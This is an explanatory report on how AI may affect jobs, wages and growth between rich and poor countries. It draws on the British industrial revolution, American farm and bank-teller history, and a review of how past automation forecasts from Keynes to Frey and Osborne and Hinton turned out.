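Low exposure protects poor countries from losing jobs, but it also limits what they gain. In the optimistic growth scenario, AI would add only 0.8 percentage points a year to their growth, making output about 8% higher after a decade. The World Bank's press release says AI could let them do "in a decade what might otherwise take a century". That may be possible for particular services, such as medical advice, but not for total output in this scenario.

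The same hopeful World Bank scenario adds 2.4 percentage points to growth in rich countries. Developing countries would still grow faster, and both groups would get richer, but developing countries would catch up more slowly than without AI. If those growth rates lasted, their total output would double relative to that of rich countries in about 56 years with AI, compared with about 25 years without it.

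This is not inevitable. The World Bank attributes about two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains to slower adoption. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) counts 1.2 billion AI users in *The Next Great Divergence*, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. But in many low-income countries only about 5% of people use AI, compared with two in three in some rich ones.

Access to AI may not be enough either. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, estimate that a country in the least productive group takes about 65 years on average to leave it if its human capital (skills and education) is below a certain threshold, and about 25 years if it is above. Cerutti and colleagues find that better preparation for AI would narrow the gap between countries but probably not close it.

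In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) expect poorer Asian economies to adopt AI later and to suffer at first from a higher cost of capital. They call the divergence temporary but possibly long-lasting.

None of these headline numbers is a poverty rate. The World Bank's growth rates come closest to a checkable income forecast, but they describe potential growth, which statisticians must estimate. Slower growth also would not refute a scenario labelled the most optimistic. The IMF paper compares GDP with what it would be in a world without AI, which nobody can observe. Alonso and colleagues describe what would happen if robots became twice as productive, but they do not say when that will happen.

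The UNDP economist Philip Schellekens predicts a new era of rising inequality between countries after 50 years of convergence (Khaleej Times, *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns*, 2025). He gives no size or date, but income statistics could eventually show whether he is right about the direction. Korinek and Stiglitz's claim about exports is easier to test, because it would be wrong if another poor country grew rich mainly by sewing clothes and assembling simple goods for export.

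## What earlier technologies did to wages and jobs

People often predict AI's effect on workers from that of an earlier technology, and Britain's industrial revolution is a favourite precedent. Their conclusion depends on which workers they look at and over what period. British cotton weavers were doing very well out of machines in 1800 but were desperately poor by 1830, while the average British worker was far better off by 1900. Anyone drawing such an analogy therefore also needs to explain why the same thing should happen again.

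### Ricardo's change of mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he withdrew this opinion in a new chapter of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, where he argued that replacing people with machines was "often very injurious" to workers.

In his example, an employer has £7,000 of buildings and tools and £13,000 of food and other necessities, with which he pays his workers. Each year they produce £15,000 of necessities, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year, half of them build a machine instead:

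| | Before | Year they build the machine | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The machine is worth £7,500, so the employer still has £20,000 of capital and the same £2,000 profit. But after he consumes that profit, only £5,500 worth of necessities remains to pay workers the next year, a cut of 58%.

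Economists no longer think that a fixed stock of goods limits wages in this way, but in newer models, too, owners can gain from a machine while the demand for labour falls. Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He thought that inventions usually arrive gradually, that cheaper goods help owners to save and hire again, and that a country which rejected machines would drive its capital abroad. He also assumed that machinery "cannot be worked without the assistance of men". In a letter of the same year, he considered machines that could do all the work and concluded that "there would be no demand for labor".

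Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, suggest that the cotton industry persuaded David Ricardo that machinery could harm workers. He had rejected that argument when the writer John Barton put it to him in 1817. He then entered Parliament, where he sat on a committee on poverty while weavers were protesting about their pay. The evidence that this changed his mind is circumstantial, though the weavers did suffer hardship.

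### The handloom weavers

Workers first spin cotton into yarn, then weave the yarn into cloth. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300. Weavers still worked at home on handlooms, and there were too few of them to weave all the cheap yarn. Many former spinners took up weaving, and by some accounts a weaver could earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

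The good years ended soon after 1800. Acemoglu and Johnson give these figures:

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly pay, in old pence | 240 | 99 |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly pay, in old pence | 121 | 124 |

A parliamentary committee calculated how many pounds of food a weaver's weekly income could buy, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The figure fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds around 1820.

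Weavers' pay more than halved while their number grew by 30%, so anyone counting only jobs would have missed the disaster. Korinek's lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes this as the normal outcome when demand for labour falls. Most adults need to work whatever the wage, so after a short period of unemployment, the main effect is lower pay.

Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom, a weaving machine used in factories, for the fall in handloom weavers' pay, but the timing only partly fits. Piece rates were already falling soon after 1800, when almost nobody used power looms. By 1820 Britain had about 14,000 of them, and factories employed only 11,000 weavers. Early power looms were hardly faster than handlooms, though by the mid-1820s they were up to seven and a half times as fast. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so an excess of weavers probably explains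 much of the early fall in pay. The power loom better explains why pay never recovered. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) reports that pay was down to 75 pence by 1830 and that only 43,000 handloom weavers remained by 1850.

Weavers had few other jobs to turn to. Machines had already taken over spinning, and the factories mostly hired women and children, who were cheaper to employ and easier to control. Many weavers also hated factory discipline enough to accept lower pay to keep working at home.

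### Whether wages lagged behind output in the whole country

The weavers were a small part of the workforce. For Britain as a whole, Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, finds that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 but the average real wage by only 12%. Since the wage equals the labour share times output per worker, these figures imply that the labour share fell by almost a quarter (1.12 ÷ 1.46 = 0.77). The pause is named after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

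Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. New inventions increased the demand for machines, buildings and cities faster than people could save for them. The yearly return on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. In Allen's model only property owners save, so investment could not speed up until profits had risen. Once the capital stock caught up, wages grew with output. When Allen runs the model without population growth, wages hardly lag, because the country has fewer extra workers to equip.

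Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's model, wages depend on whether investment keeps up with technology. In both cases, investment supports wages only because the new machines still need workers.

Crafts disputes how much workers lost to owners. Newer data put the growth in output per worker at 38% instead of 46%. Crafts also separates two ways of adjusting wages for prices. What a worker can buy depends on the price of bread and rent. The labour share depends on the price of everything the country produces, including exported cloth, which was getting much cheaper. By the second measure wages kept up with output:

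| Change between 1780 and 1840 | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | +46% | +12% |
| Crafts, wages measured by what workers bought | +38% | +21% |
| Crafts, wages measured by what Britain produced | +38% | +44% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | – | +35% |
| Clark | – | +47% |

In Crafts's figures, the labour share rose from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, while in Allen's it fell to 44%. Profits took a growing share of income, but mostly from landowners. Britain's terms of trade fell by 44% between 1801 and 1840, so foreigners who bought cheap British cloth shared in the gains.

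The wage figures in the last two rows come from other historians. *Unreal wages* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) uses the pay of workers hired by the year, which avoids guessing how many days a day labourer worked. Gregory Clark used a different price index, which Allen considers worse than the older ones. Allen also notes that wages pause in Clark's series too, though less dramatically. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either alternative to Allen's wage data.

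Wage growth was clearly slow, since even Clark's figure amounts to only 0.6% a year, but a large shift of income from workers to owners of capital is not well established. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, published by the technology think tank ITIF, is therefore right to call the usual story contested. But nobody in this dispute denies what happened to the weavers, and Crafts calls the effect of machinery on some workers "devastating".

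Crafts thinks wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and had its largest effect nearly a century after James Watt's patent of 1769. The population meanwhile grew by 1.1% a year. Judging by earlier centuries, this growth should have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820, so a small rise was a fairly good result. The period is therefore a poor precedent for forecasts in which AI makes output soar and owners take all of it.

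### Acemoglu and Johnson's lesson from the period

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks for people or a lot of hiring in related industries, and if workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. They think early industrial Britain mostly lacked both conditions. New tasks were rare before the railways of the 1830s. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, the law kept workers from bargaining together, and factory owners agreed not to hire people who had quit other local employers. After about 1850, new industries created more varied work, and workers gradually gained votes and unions.

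Other evidence fits this account less well. Crafts cites estimates that lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6% of the total in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, so new kinds of work were spreading earlier than Acemoglu and Johnson suggest. The timing of political reforms doesn't closely match the rise in wages either. Parliament lifted its ban on unions in 1824, and most men could not vote until 1884, but in Allen's data wages began to rise quickly around 1840. Allen's model also produces the turning point in wages without any change in bargaining power.

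Power probably mattered more for working conditions than for average pay. Acemoglu and Johnson, following the historian E. P. Thompson, stress that weavers at home had set their own hours and worked alongside their families, which they could not do in a factory. Real wage figures leave out this loss, as well as the shorter lives of people in cities. A child born in a large English town in the 1860s could expect to live 33 years, compared with 46.5 in the countryside, according to the Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work*.

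Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that governments and firms can choose between AI systems that replace or monitor workers and systems that give them better information and new tasks. The British evidence suggests there was more choice over factory conditions than over whether to adopt the power loom. An owner could have run the same looms with shorter hours, but would have found it hard to keep paying handloom weavers once a machine was seven times as fast.

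### The move out of farming

The move of American workers out of agriculture, the largest shift of workers in the country's history, went much better on average. Harvard Business Review's *AI Is Making Economists Rethink the Story of Automation* puts the share of American workers in agriculture at 41% in 1900 and 2% in 2000. Over that century, wages rose and working hours fell.

The shift was slow enough for much of it to happen between generations. Because the American workforce grew about fivefold over the century, the number of farm workers fell only to roughly a quarter of its starting level, or about 1.4% a year. If a career lasts 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year. On average, farming could therefore shrink without anyone leaving in mid-career, as long as enough farmers' children chose other work. Tabarrok makes the same argument about accountants and nurses.

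The years from 1940 to 1970 were much harder than the average suggests. Farm employment fell by more than 3% a year, faster than farmers retired. Farmers who owned land could sell it, but hired hands and tenants had none to sell. In the American South, mechanical cotton pickers replaced many sharecroppers, who farmed someone else's land for part of the crop and were often Black. Many of them moved to northern cities. Threshing machines had earlier wiped out the winter earnings of many farm labourers in England, who rioted from 1830 to 1832.

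Economists for Inclusive Prosperity's *Labor in the Age of Automation and Artificial Intelligence* observes that after severe disruptions, at least the children of displaced workers found better jobs. That is true of farming, but it implies that some of the parents did not find better jobs themselves. If AI halved the number of jobs in an occupation over ten years, employment would fall by 6.7% a year, and retirement would account for well under half of that decline.

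### Bank tellers and cash machines

Cash machines are the favourite modern example of automation that did not destroy jobs. American banks began installing them around 1970, and by 2010 there were roughly 400,000. The number of bank tellers still rose, from about half a million in 1980 to around 600,000 in the late 2000s.

The economist James Bessen attributes this to the falling cost of running a branch. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from about 20 tellers to 13. Because branches were cheaper to run, banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by about 43%. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services.

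With 13 tellers per urban branch instead of 20, banks needed 54% more branches to keep the same number of tellers. The number of urban branches rose by only 43%, which left about 7% fewer tellers in them, so the national rise in teller jobs must have come from elsewhere. Some of the new branches had little to do with cash machines, because American states were lifting legal limits on where banks could open.

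Then customers began to bank online and by phone. Banks closed branches, and the number of tellers has fallen by more than a third from its peak. Cash machines had taken over one of the tellers' tasks, while the opening of more branches kept their other tasks in demand. Online and phone banking removed much of the need to visit a branch. Handloom weavers went through the same sequence, gaining when machines took over spinning but losing once machines could weave as well.

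### Whether AI belongs with these technologies

Those who trust the historical record point to its length and variety. Transformer lists the printing press, steam, electricity, farm machinery and the internet among the technologies that did not cause the mass unemployment people feared. The economist Aaron Edlin, quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026), agrees about the record but adds that "this time could be different".

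David Autor, the labour economist who helped trace new job titles in census records, argued in a 2024 essay that AI could continue the pattern by letting people with less training do work now reserved for experts. Nurse practitioners, for example, already diagnose patients and prescribe medicines, which only doctors used to do. With good AI advice, many more people could take on such work, and middle-skilled jobs might recover some of the ground they have lost since 1980.

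Korinek reads the same history as a warning. Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England, divides economic history by what is scarce:

| | Scarce | Can be multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Before industry | Land | Labour |
| Industrial age | Labour | Capital |
| Age of AI | Not yet clear, perhaps energy or minerals | Capital and labour |

Once machines and inventions began to multiply faster than people did, workers became scarce, and living standards in rich countries rose about twentyfold. If firms can add labour by building another server farm or robot, workers lose that scarcity, and AI reverses what the industrial revolution eventually did for them. (Korinek is affiliated with the Anthropic Institute, part of an AI company, but presents these views as his own.)

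Allen's simulation gives this argument some support. Rapid population growth helped to hold British wages down while capital was short, and adding many AI workers could do the same on a much larger scale. After 1860 wages rose despite equally fast population growth because investment had caught up, though that investment went into machines that needed people to run them.

The past two centuries are a weaker guide to AI because the technologies of that period, though varied, all left people better than machines at a great deal of other work. The record doesn't show what happens when that is no longer true. In an interview with Transformer, the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared AI with the machines that made human strength nearly worthless. After those machines arrived, people earned their living by skill and thought. Korinek told Transformer that displaced workers will have "nothing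 to switch to" if AI can learn new jobs as well as old ones.

Autor and Korinek mostly describe different stages of AI. A nurse with an AI adviser earns a good wage as long as the two together do better than the AI and a robot would without the nurse. Autor's forecast could therefore be right for years before Korinek's comes true, just as the weavers had good years before the power loom.

History is more useful for showing how long workers have had to adjust. Spinners who moved to weaving had roughly a generation before weaving was mechanized too, and American bank tellers had more than 30 years between the first cash machines and the decline of their occupation. If AI can do a new job within a few years of people moving into it, retraining will not protect workers as it did when each machine could do only one kind of work.

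## How past forecasts of automation turned out

People have been forecasting what automation will do to work for about a century, long enough to check some of the results. For most of these forecasts to come true, machines had to become able to do the work, firms had to adopt them, and the economy had to respond as the forecaster expected, for example by leaving displaced workers without other jobs. The step at which a forecast failed affects how much it can be used to judge forecasts about AI. For example, if a forecast of job losses was wrong because machines could not do the work, its failure is weak evidence about the effects of machines that can.

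### Keynes on income and the working week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He thought people might then share the remaining work by each working fifteen hours a week.

Keynes's income forecast required growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year, which makes it roughly 6.7 times as high after 96 years. Keynes had assumed no important wars and no important increase in population, but income grew despite a world war and a roughly fourfold increase in the world's population.

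The working week has not fallen to the 15 hours Keynes forecast. Full-time workers in rich countries still mostly work 35 to 40 hours, although they could afford to work much less. Someone on the average income who cut a 38-hour week to 15 at the same hourly pay would keep 39% of their income, which is still about 2.6 times the 1930 average. Machines improved and firms adopted them much as Keynes expected, but people took most of the gain as more goods rather than shorter hours.

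Keynes saw how this might happen. He separated needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have from needs that they satisfy only by getting ahead of them. He admitted that the second kind might have no limit, but he expected the first kind to matter more. Pecchi and Piga write in *Revisiting Keynes* that he envisioned people losing the desire to consume for the sake of consumption. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, puts more weight on inequality. Most American families' incomes have grown more slowly than the average, so fewer of them could afford the short week than the arithmetic above implies. People also took some of the extra leisure as longer schooling, holidays and retirement, which weekly hours leave out.

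Keynes also warned of "technological unemployment", which happens when machines save labour faster than people find new uses for it. He called it a temporary phase, and so far he has been right.

### The automation scare of the 1960s

Forecasts became much bolder after computers arrived. In a 1957 speech, Herbert Simon and his fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) notes that they expected major changes within about ten years, including a computer becoming world chess champion. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, about thirty years later than they predicted.

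Simon also predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) dates this prediction to 1956, but it appears in books Simon published in the 1960s, which moves the deadline from 1976 to the 1980s. The prediction failed by either date. Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, and his forecast also failed.

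But Simon did not expect mass unemployment. When the economist Robert Heilbroner argued that automation would eventually cause it, Simon replied in The New York Review of Books that machines had displaced workers from farms and factories but not, on balance, from the labour market. *Automation Anxiety* (2013) reports that he expected average family income to reach $28,000 in 1966 dollars soon after 2000. That is roughly $280,000 in today's money, far more than the average American family earns. Reaching it required growth of 3% a year. Growth was actually 2%, a rate at which incomes take about 60 years to rise as much as he expected in 40.

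Simon forecast full employment in a world where machines could do everything. He was right that people would keep their jobs, but those machines did not arrive, so the outcome did not test his economics.

Others expected a crisis. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of activists and academics, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. According to an editorial in Life magazine that year, the committee warned of an imminent job crisis that made the system of work and wages "no longer viable". It wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income.

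Computer-controlled automation had hardly begun by 1965. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books cited the journalist Charles Silberman, who had looked for a fully automated process in any major American industry that year, ten years after computers came into use, and found none.

The government's commission on automation disagreed with the committee about the cause of unemployment. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), it concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". It blamed the high unemployment of the previous years on spending that had grown too slowly to employ a growing and more productive workforce, and it did not expect the pace of technical progress to change sharply over the next decade. It still recommended public jobs and a minimum income for families.

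Events supported the commission's view that demand mattered more than technology, at least for machines as limited as those of the 1960s. When growth picked up late in that decade, unemployment fell to 3.5% while computers kept spreading.

### Leontief and Rifkin

In the mid-1980s Wassily Leontief, who had compared workers to horses, worked with the economist Faye Duchin to project American labour needs to 2000. They used a detailed model of what each industry buys from the others. They estimated that intensive automation would let firms produce the same goods with about 10% less labour, and they expected clerical workers to become a much smaller share of the workforce.

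The number of Americans with jobs rose from about 101 million in 1983 to 137 million in 2000. This does not refute Leontief and Duchin's 10% figure, because they asked how much labour it would take to produce a fixed list of goods. Such a figure cannot predict employment because it leaves out changes in how much people buy, and by 2000 they were buying far more goods.

Jeremy Rifkin went further in *The End of Work* (1995). He wrote that machines could potentially replace more than 90 million of America's 124 million workers "in the years ahead". Michael Handel's 2022 study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics allows a check, because it follows 669 occupations from 1999 to 2018:

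| American occupations, 1999–2018 | Change in jobs |
|---|---|
| All 669 | +19.5 million (+17%) |
| Those that lost more than 5% of their jobs | −8.5 million (−31%) |
| Those that lost more than 45% of their jobs | −4.4 million (−62%) |

The jobs lost in the last group equalled only 3.8% of all jobs in 1999. The total slightly overstates how well employment held up, because the adult population grew faster than the number of jobs, so the share of adults in work fell from about 64% to 60%. Ageing accounts for much of that fall, and the whole fall is tiny compared with Rifkin's figure.

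Leontief and Duchin correctly projected that clerical jobs would decline, but they underestimated how long firms would take to eliminate them. Most of the decline came after their deadline. Between 1999 and 2018, the number of typists fell by 80%, switchboard operators by 71% and data entry keyers by 66%. Handel traces most of the large losses to technologies that were already old, such as the personal computer of the early 1980s.

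### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), the best-known automation forecast of this century, put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation. It popularized *exposure scoring*, a method now common in work on AI, in which researchers rate each occupation by how well machines could do its tasks.

Frey and Osborne began by gathering machine-learning researchers at a workshop in Oxford. Together they went through the official task lists of 70 occupations. They gave an occupation a 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

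They then trained an algorithm to extend these labels to 702 occupations. It used nine official ratings of what each job requires. Three ratings covered dexterity and cramped workspaces, two covered originality and knowledge of the fine arts, and four covered social skills such as persuasion and caring for others. Frey and Osborne considered these the main obstacles to automation. The algorithm turned the ratings into a score f and the score into a probability:

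probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70%, the level at which Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk. They got the 47% figure by counting every job in those high-risk occupations.

When they trained the algorithm on half of the labels, it predicted the other half well. This shows that the labels were consistent, but not that the researchers at the workshop were right about what machines could do.

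Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, found that the result depends heavily on the 70% cut-off. At 50%, the share of jobs at high risk would be 64%, and at 90% it would be 31%. They also pointed out that the predictions contradict the theory behind them, because jobs that need more dexterity came out as easier to automate. And they doubted that the workshop understood some of the jobs, such as accounting, which it labelled fully automatable. They argued that accountants have to interpret information, which they considered beyond AI, but language models now do a good deal of that.

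Frey and Osborne wrote that 47% of jobs were "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs firms would automate. They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and new demand, so the 47% covers only one of the three conditions, the ability of machines. But they also wrote that high-risk occupations were likely to go "relatively soon", and many readers took the number as a forecast of job losses. The New Statesman reported that one of the designers of Finland's basic income trial cited the study. In the same article, seven years after the study, Frey still called it "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

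Later researchers lowered the figure. According to the OECD, an approach based on individual workers' reports of their tasks gave 14% across rich countries and 10% for the United States. Coelli and Borland doubt that a similar estimate of 9% is any better, because its data divide the workforce into only 39 broad groups, which hides differences between jobs.

### What happened in the high-risk occupations

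Three studies have compared such scores with later employment. Coelli and Borland used the original scores for the United States. Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, looked at 21 countries with the OECD's revised scores. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, returned to the original scores for a later period:

| | Period | High-risk jobs | Comparison |
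|---|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland | 2013–18 | +7% | +11% (all other jobs) |
| Georgieff and Milanez | 2012–19 | +6% | +18% (low-risk jobs) |
| Broady and colleagues | 2019–24 | −3% | +8% (low-risk jobs) |

In each case high-risk jobs did worse, so the scores have some predictive value. But economists had long sorted jobs by whether they follow a routine, and once Coelli and Borland accounted for that, the scores no longer helped to explain which occupations grew. The number of personal care aides, an occupation Frey and Osborne scored as high-risk, nearly doubled within five years.

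The third study is the weakest. Broady and colleagues averaged employment changes across only 70 occupations, chosen for their very high or very low scores on a newer measure of AI exposure, and weighted small and large occupations equally. Employment of fashion and other models rose by 131%. Without them, the high-risk average would be about −6% instead of −3%, the same as for moderate-risk jobs.

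Their data are more useful for showing where Frey and Osborne misjudged the technology. The newer measure comes from a study of 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in 2024, and a higher score means that people successfully used it for more of the occupation's work:

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Copilot score | Jobs, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | 0.40 | −51% |
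| Roofers | 90% | 0.01 | +5% |
| Dishwashers | 77% | 0.02 | −8% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 0.49 | −9% |
| Mathematicians | 5% | 0.39 | −16% |
| Writers and authors | 4% | 0.45 | +4% |

Frey and Osborne expected creative work to be among the last that machines would take over. They thought a computer would need a database as rich as human knowledge to make a subtle joke. Language models acquired something close to that from text, and they could write long before machines could mend roofs. By 2024, people in one experiment had rated an early ChatGPT model's jokes at least as funny as those written by humans.

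Exposure scores therefore go out of date whenever AI improves in unexpected ways. Even an accurate score does not predict whether firms will use the technology to replace people, or whether cheaper output will bring in enough customers to keep everyone employed.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to The New Republic, he thought it obvious that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed. American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, and demand for them is growing fast, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

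According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he now expects AI and radiologists to read most images together.

He was partly right about image analysis. Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs* describes AI that may be more reliable on average for certain images but still makes mistakes no human would, so radiologists have to check its work. They also have other tasks, such as advising the doctors who order the scans.

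Demand also grew, which CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* attributes to more use of imaging in diagnosis and an ageing population. If radiologists spend 40% of their time reading images and AI halves that time, each scan takes 20% less of their time overall. Hospitals would then need as many radiologists as before if the number of scans rose by 25%.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice to stop training radiologists, and the advice was worse. Qualifying as a radiologist takes about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed the advice, hardly any new radiologists would have started work since about 2021. The young doctor who wrote the New Republic article knows people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

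### Forecasts that expected too little

The failed alarms might suggest that it is always safe to bet on continuity, but forecasters have made mistakes in that direction too.

For much of the twentieth century, economists treated the labour share as a constant. Around 1960, Nicholas Kaldor listed it among the regularities that any theory of growth should explain. Economists built it into many models by setting the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour at 1. In the American business data that Jones and Tonetti use, however, labour's share fell by nine percentage points between 2000 and 2023. For any given output, workers as a group therefore receive 13% less than they would have at the old share. Economists can no longer assume that the share is constant, but they still disagree about how much of the fall is due to automation.

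Official job forecasts were also too cautious about some of the occupations that writers on automation had singled out. Handel compares the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2008 to 2018 with the result:

| Occupation | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
| Journalists and similar jobs | −6% | −28% |
| Ticket agents | +8% | −21% |
| Tax preparers | +3% | −10% |

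Automation was not the only cause of the loss of programming jobs, which the bureau attributes mostly to firms moving the work abroad. Jobs for software developers, meanwhile, grew. The bureau also made the opposite error with farm jobs, projecting a small fall when they rose by 9%.

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI itself by a wide margin. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute scored the first answers in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four questions concerned AI progress:

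| What AI achieved | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21% | 9% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 9% | 2% |

If the superforecasters' probabilities had been accurate, about one in ten results like these would have come true, but all four did. The same improvement in language models produced all four, so they count as one large surprise rather than four independent ones.

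The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general, either. They expected far more progress than occurred in removing carbon dioxide from the air and making cheap hydrogen with renewable electricity. The two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions scored so far, and the typical participant did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

In the tournament, the forecasters with the best general records were the most wrong about what AI could do. It is too early to tell whether they are wrong about the economy. The question about labour-force participation in rich countries, for instance, resolves in 2030.

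### Forecasts that cannot be scored

To score a forecast, one needs a date and a threshold, meaning a measurable result that would make it true. Many of the most influential ones lack at least one of these:

| Forecast | Date | Threshold | Result | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes on income | 2030 | 4 to 8 times as high | On course | Nothing so far |
| Keynes on hours | 2030 | 15 a week | Mostly 35 to 40 | Economy's response |
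| Simon | 1970s or 1980s | Machines can do all human work | Wrong | Ability |
| Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution | "Imminent" | None | Unemployment fell | Ability, adoption |
| US commission | About 1976 | No sharp break in technical progress | Right | Nothing |
| Leontief and Duchin | 2000 | 10% less labour for the same goods | Not directly observable; jobs rose by over a third | Adoption, for clerical work |
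| Rifkin | None | 90 million jobs vulnerable | Jobs rose | Adoption, economy's response |
| Frey and Osborne | "Perhaps a decade or two" | 47% of jobs automatable | Ranking weakly right | Ability, in an unexpected order |
| Hinton | 2021 or 2026 | Better than radiologists | Partly right for images, wrong for jobs | Ability, economy's response |
| Superforecasters on the Olympiad | 2025 | Gold-medal level | Happened, at 2% | Ability, underestimated |

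To be testable, a forecast about automation needs a date, a threshold, and some way to tell automation apart from other causes. The social scientist Donald Michael predicted in the 1960s that cybernation would "disrupt the whole labor market" within ten to twenty years, but almost any decade contains something one could call disruption. If a forecast has a threshold but no date, the forecaster can always say that the event is still coming. In 1978 the BBC programme *Horizon* warned that microchips would eliminate "millions of jobs", according to Chicago Booth Review. British unemployment did pass three million in the 1980s, but economists mostly blame recession and the government's fight against inflation.

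The claim that workers always find new jobs has the same defect, because its supporters rarely say by when displaced workers should have found work or what it should pay.

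## What economists, forecasters and AI companies predict now

Some current forecasts are much easier to score than the older ones. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected numerical forecasts of the American economy in 2030 and 2050 from economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took an average of eight hours to complete.

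Participants first forecast what they actually expected. They then made the same forecasts for three levels of AI progress by 2030, and gave the probability of each:

| Progress | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; drive a taxi anywhere people can | 47.4% |
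| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people; help out in any home or factory | 14.0% |

A task counts as within AI's ability only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios describe what AI could do, not how many firms would use it.

### What economists expect by 2050

| Economists' median forecast | Latest figure | Expected in 2050 | In 2050 after rapid progress |
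|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour-force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

In the economists' median forecasts, the American economy stays within its historical range even after rapid AI progress. Growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, notes that labor force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s and that the richest tenth last held 80% of wealth in 1939. Economists expect unemployment of only 6% in this scenario, so they must think that most people who permanently lose their work will stop looking for a job. These outcomes are far milder than wages falling below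 subsistence, which Barnett gives a 1 in 3 chance of happening within 20 years.

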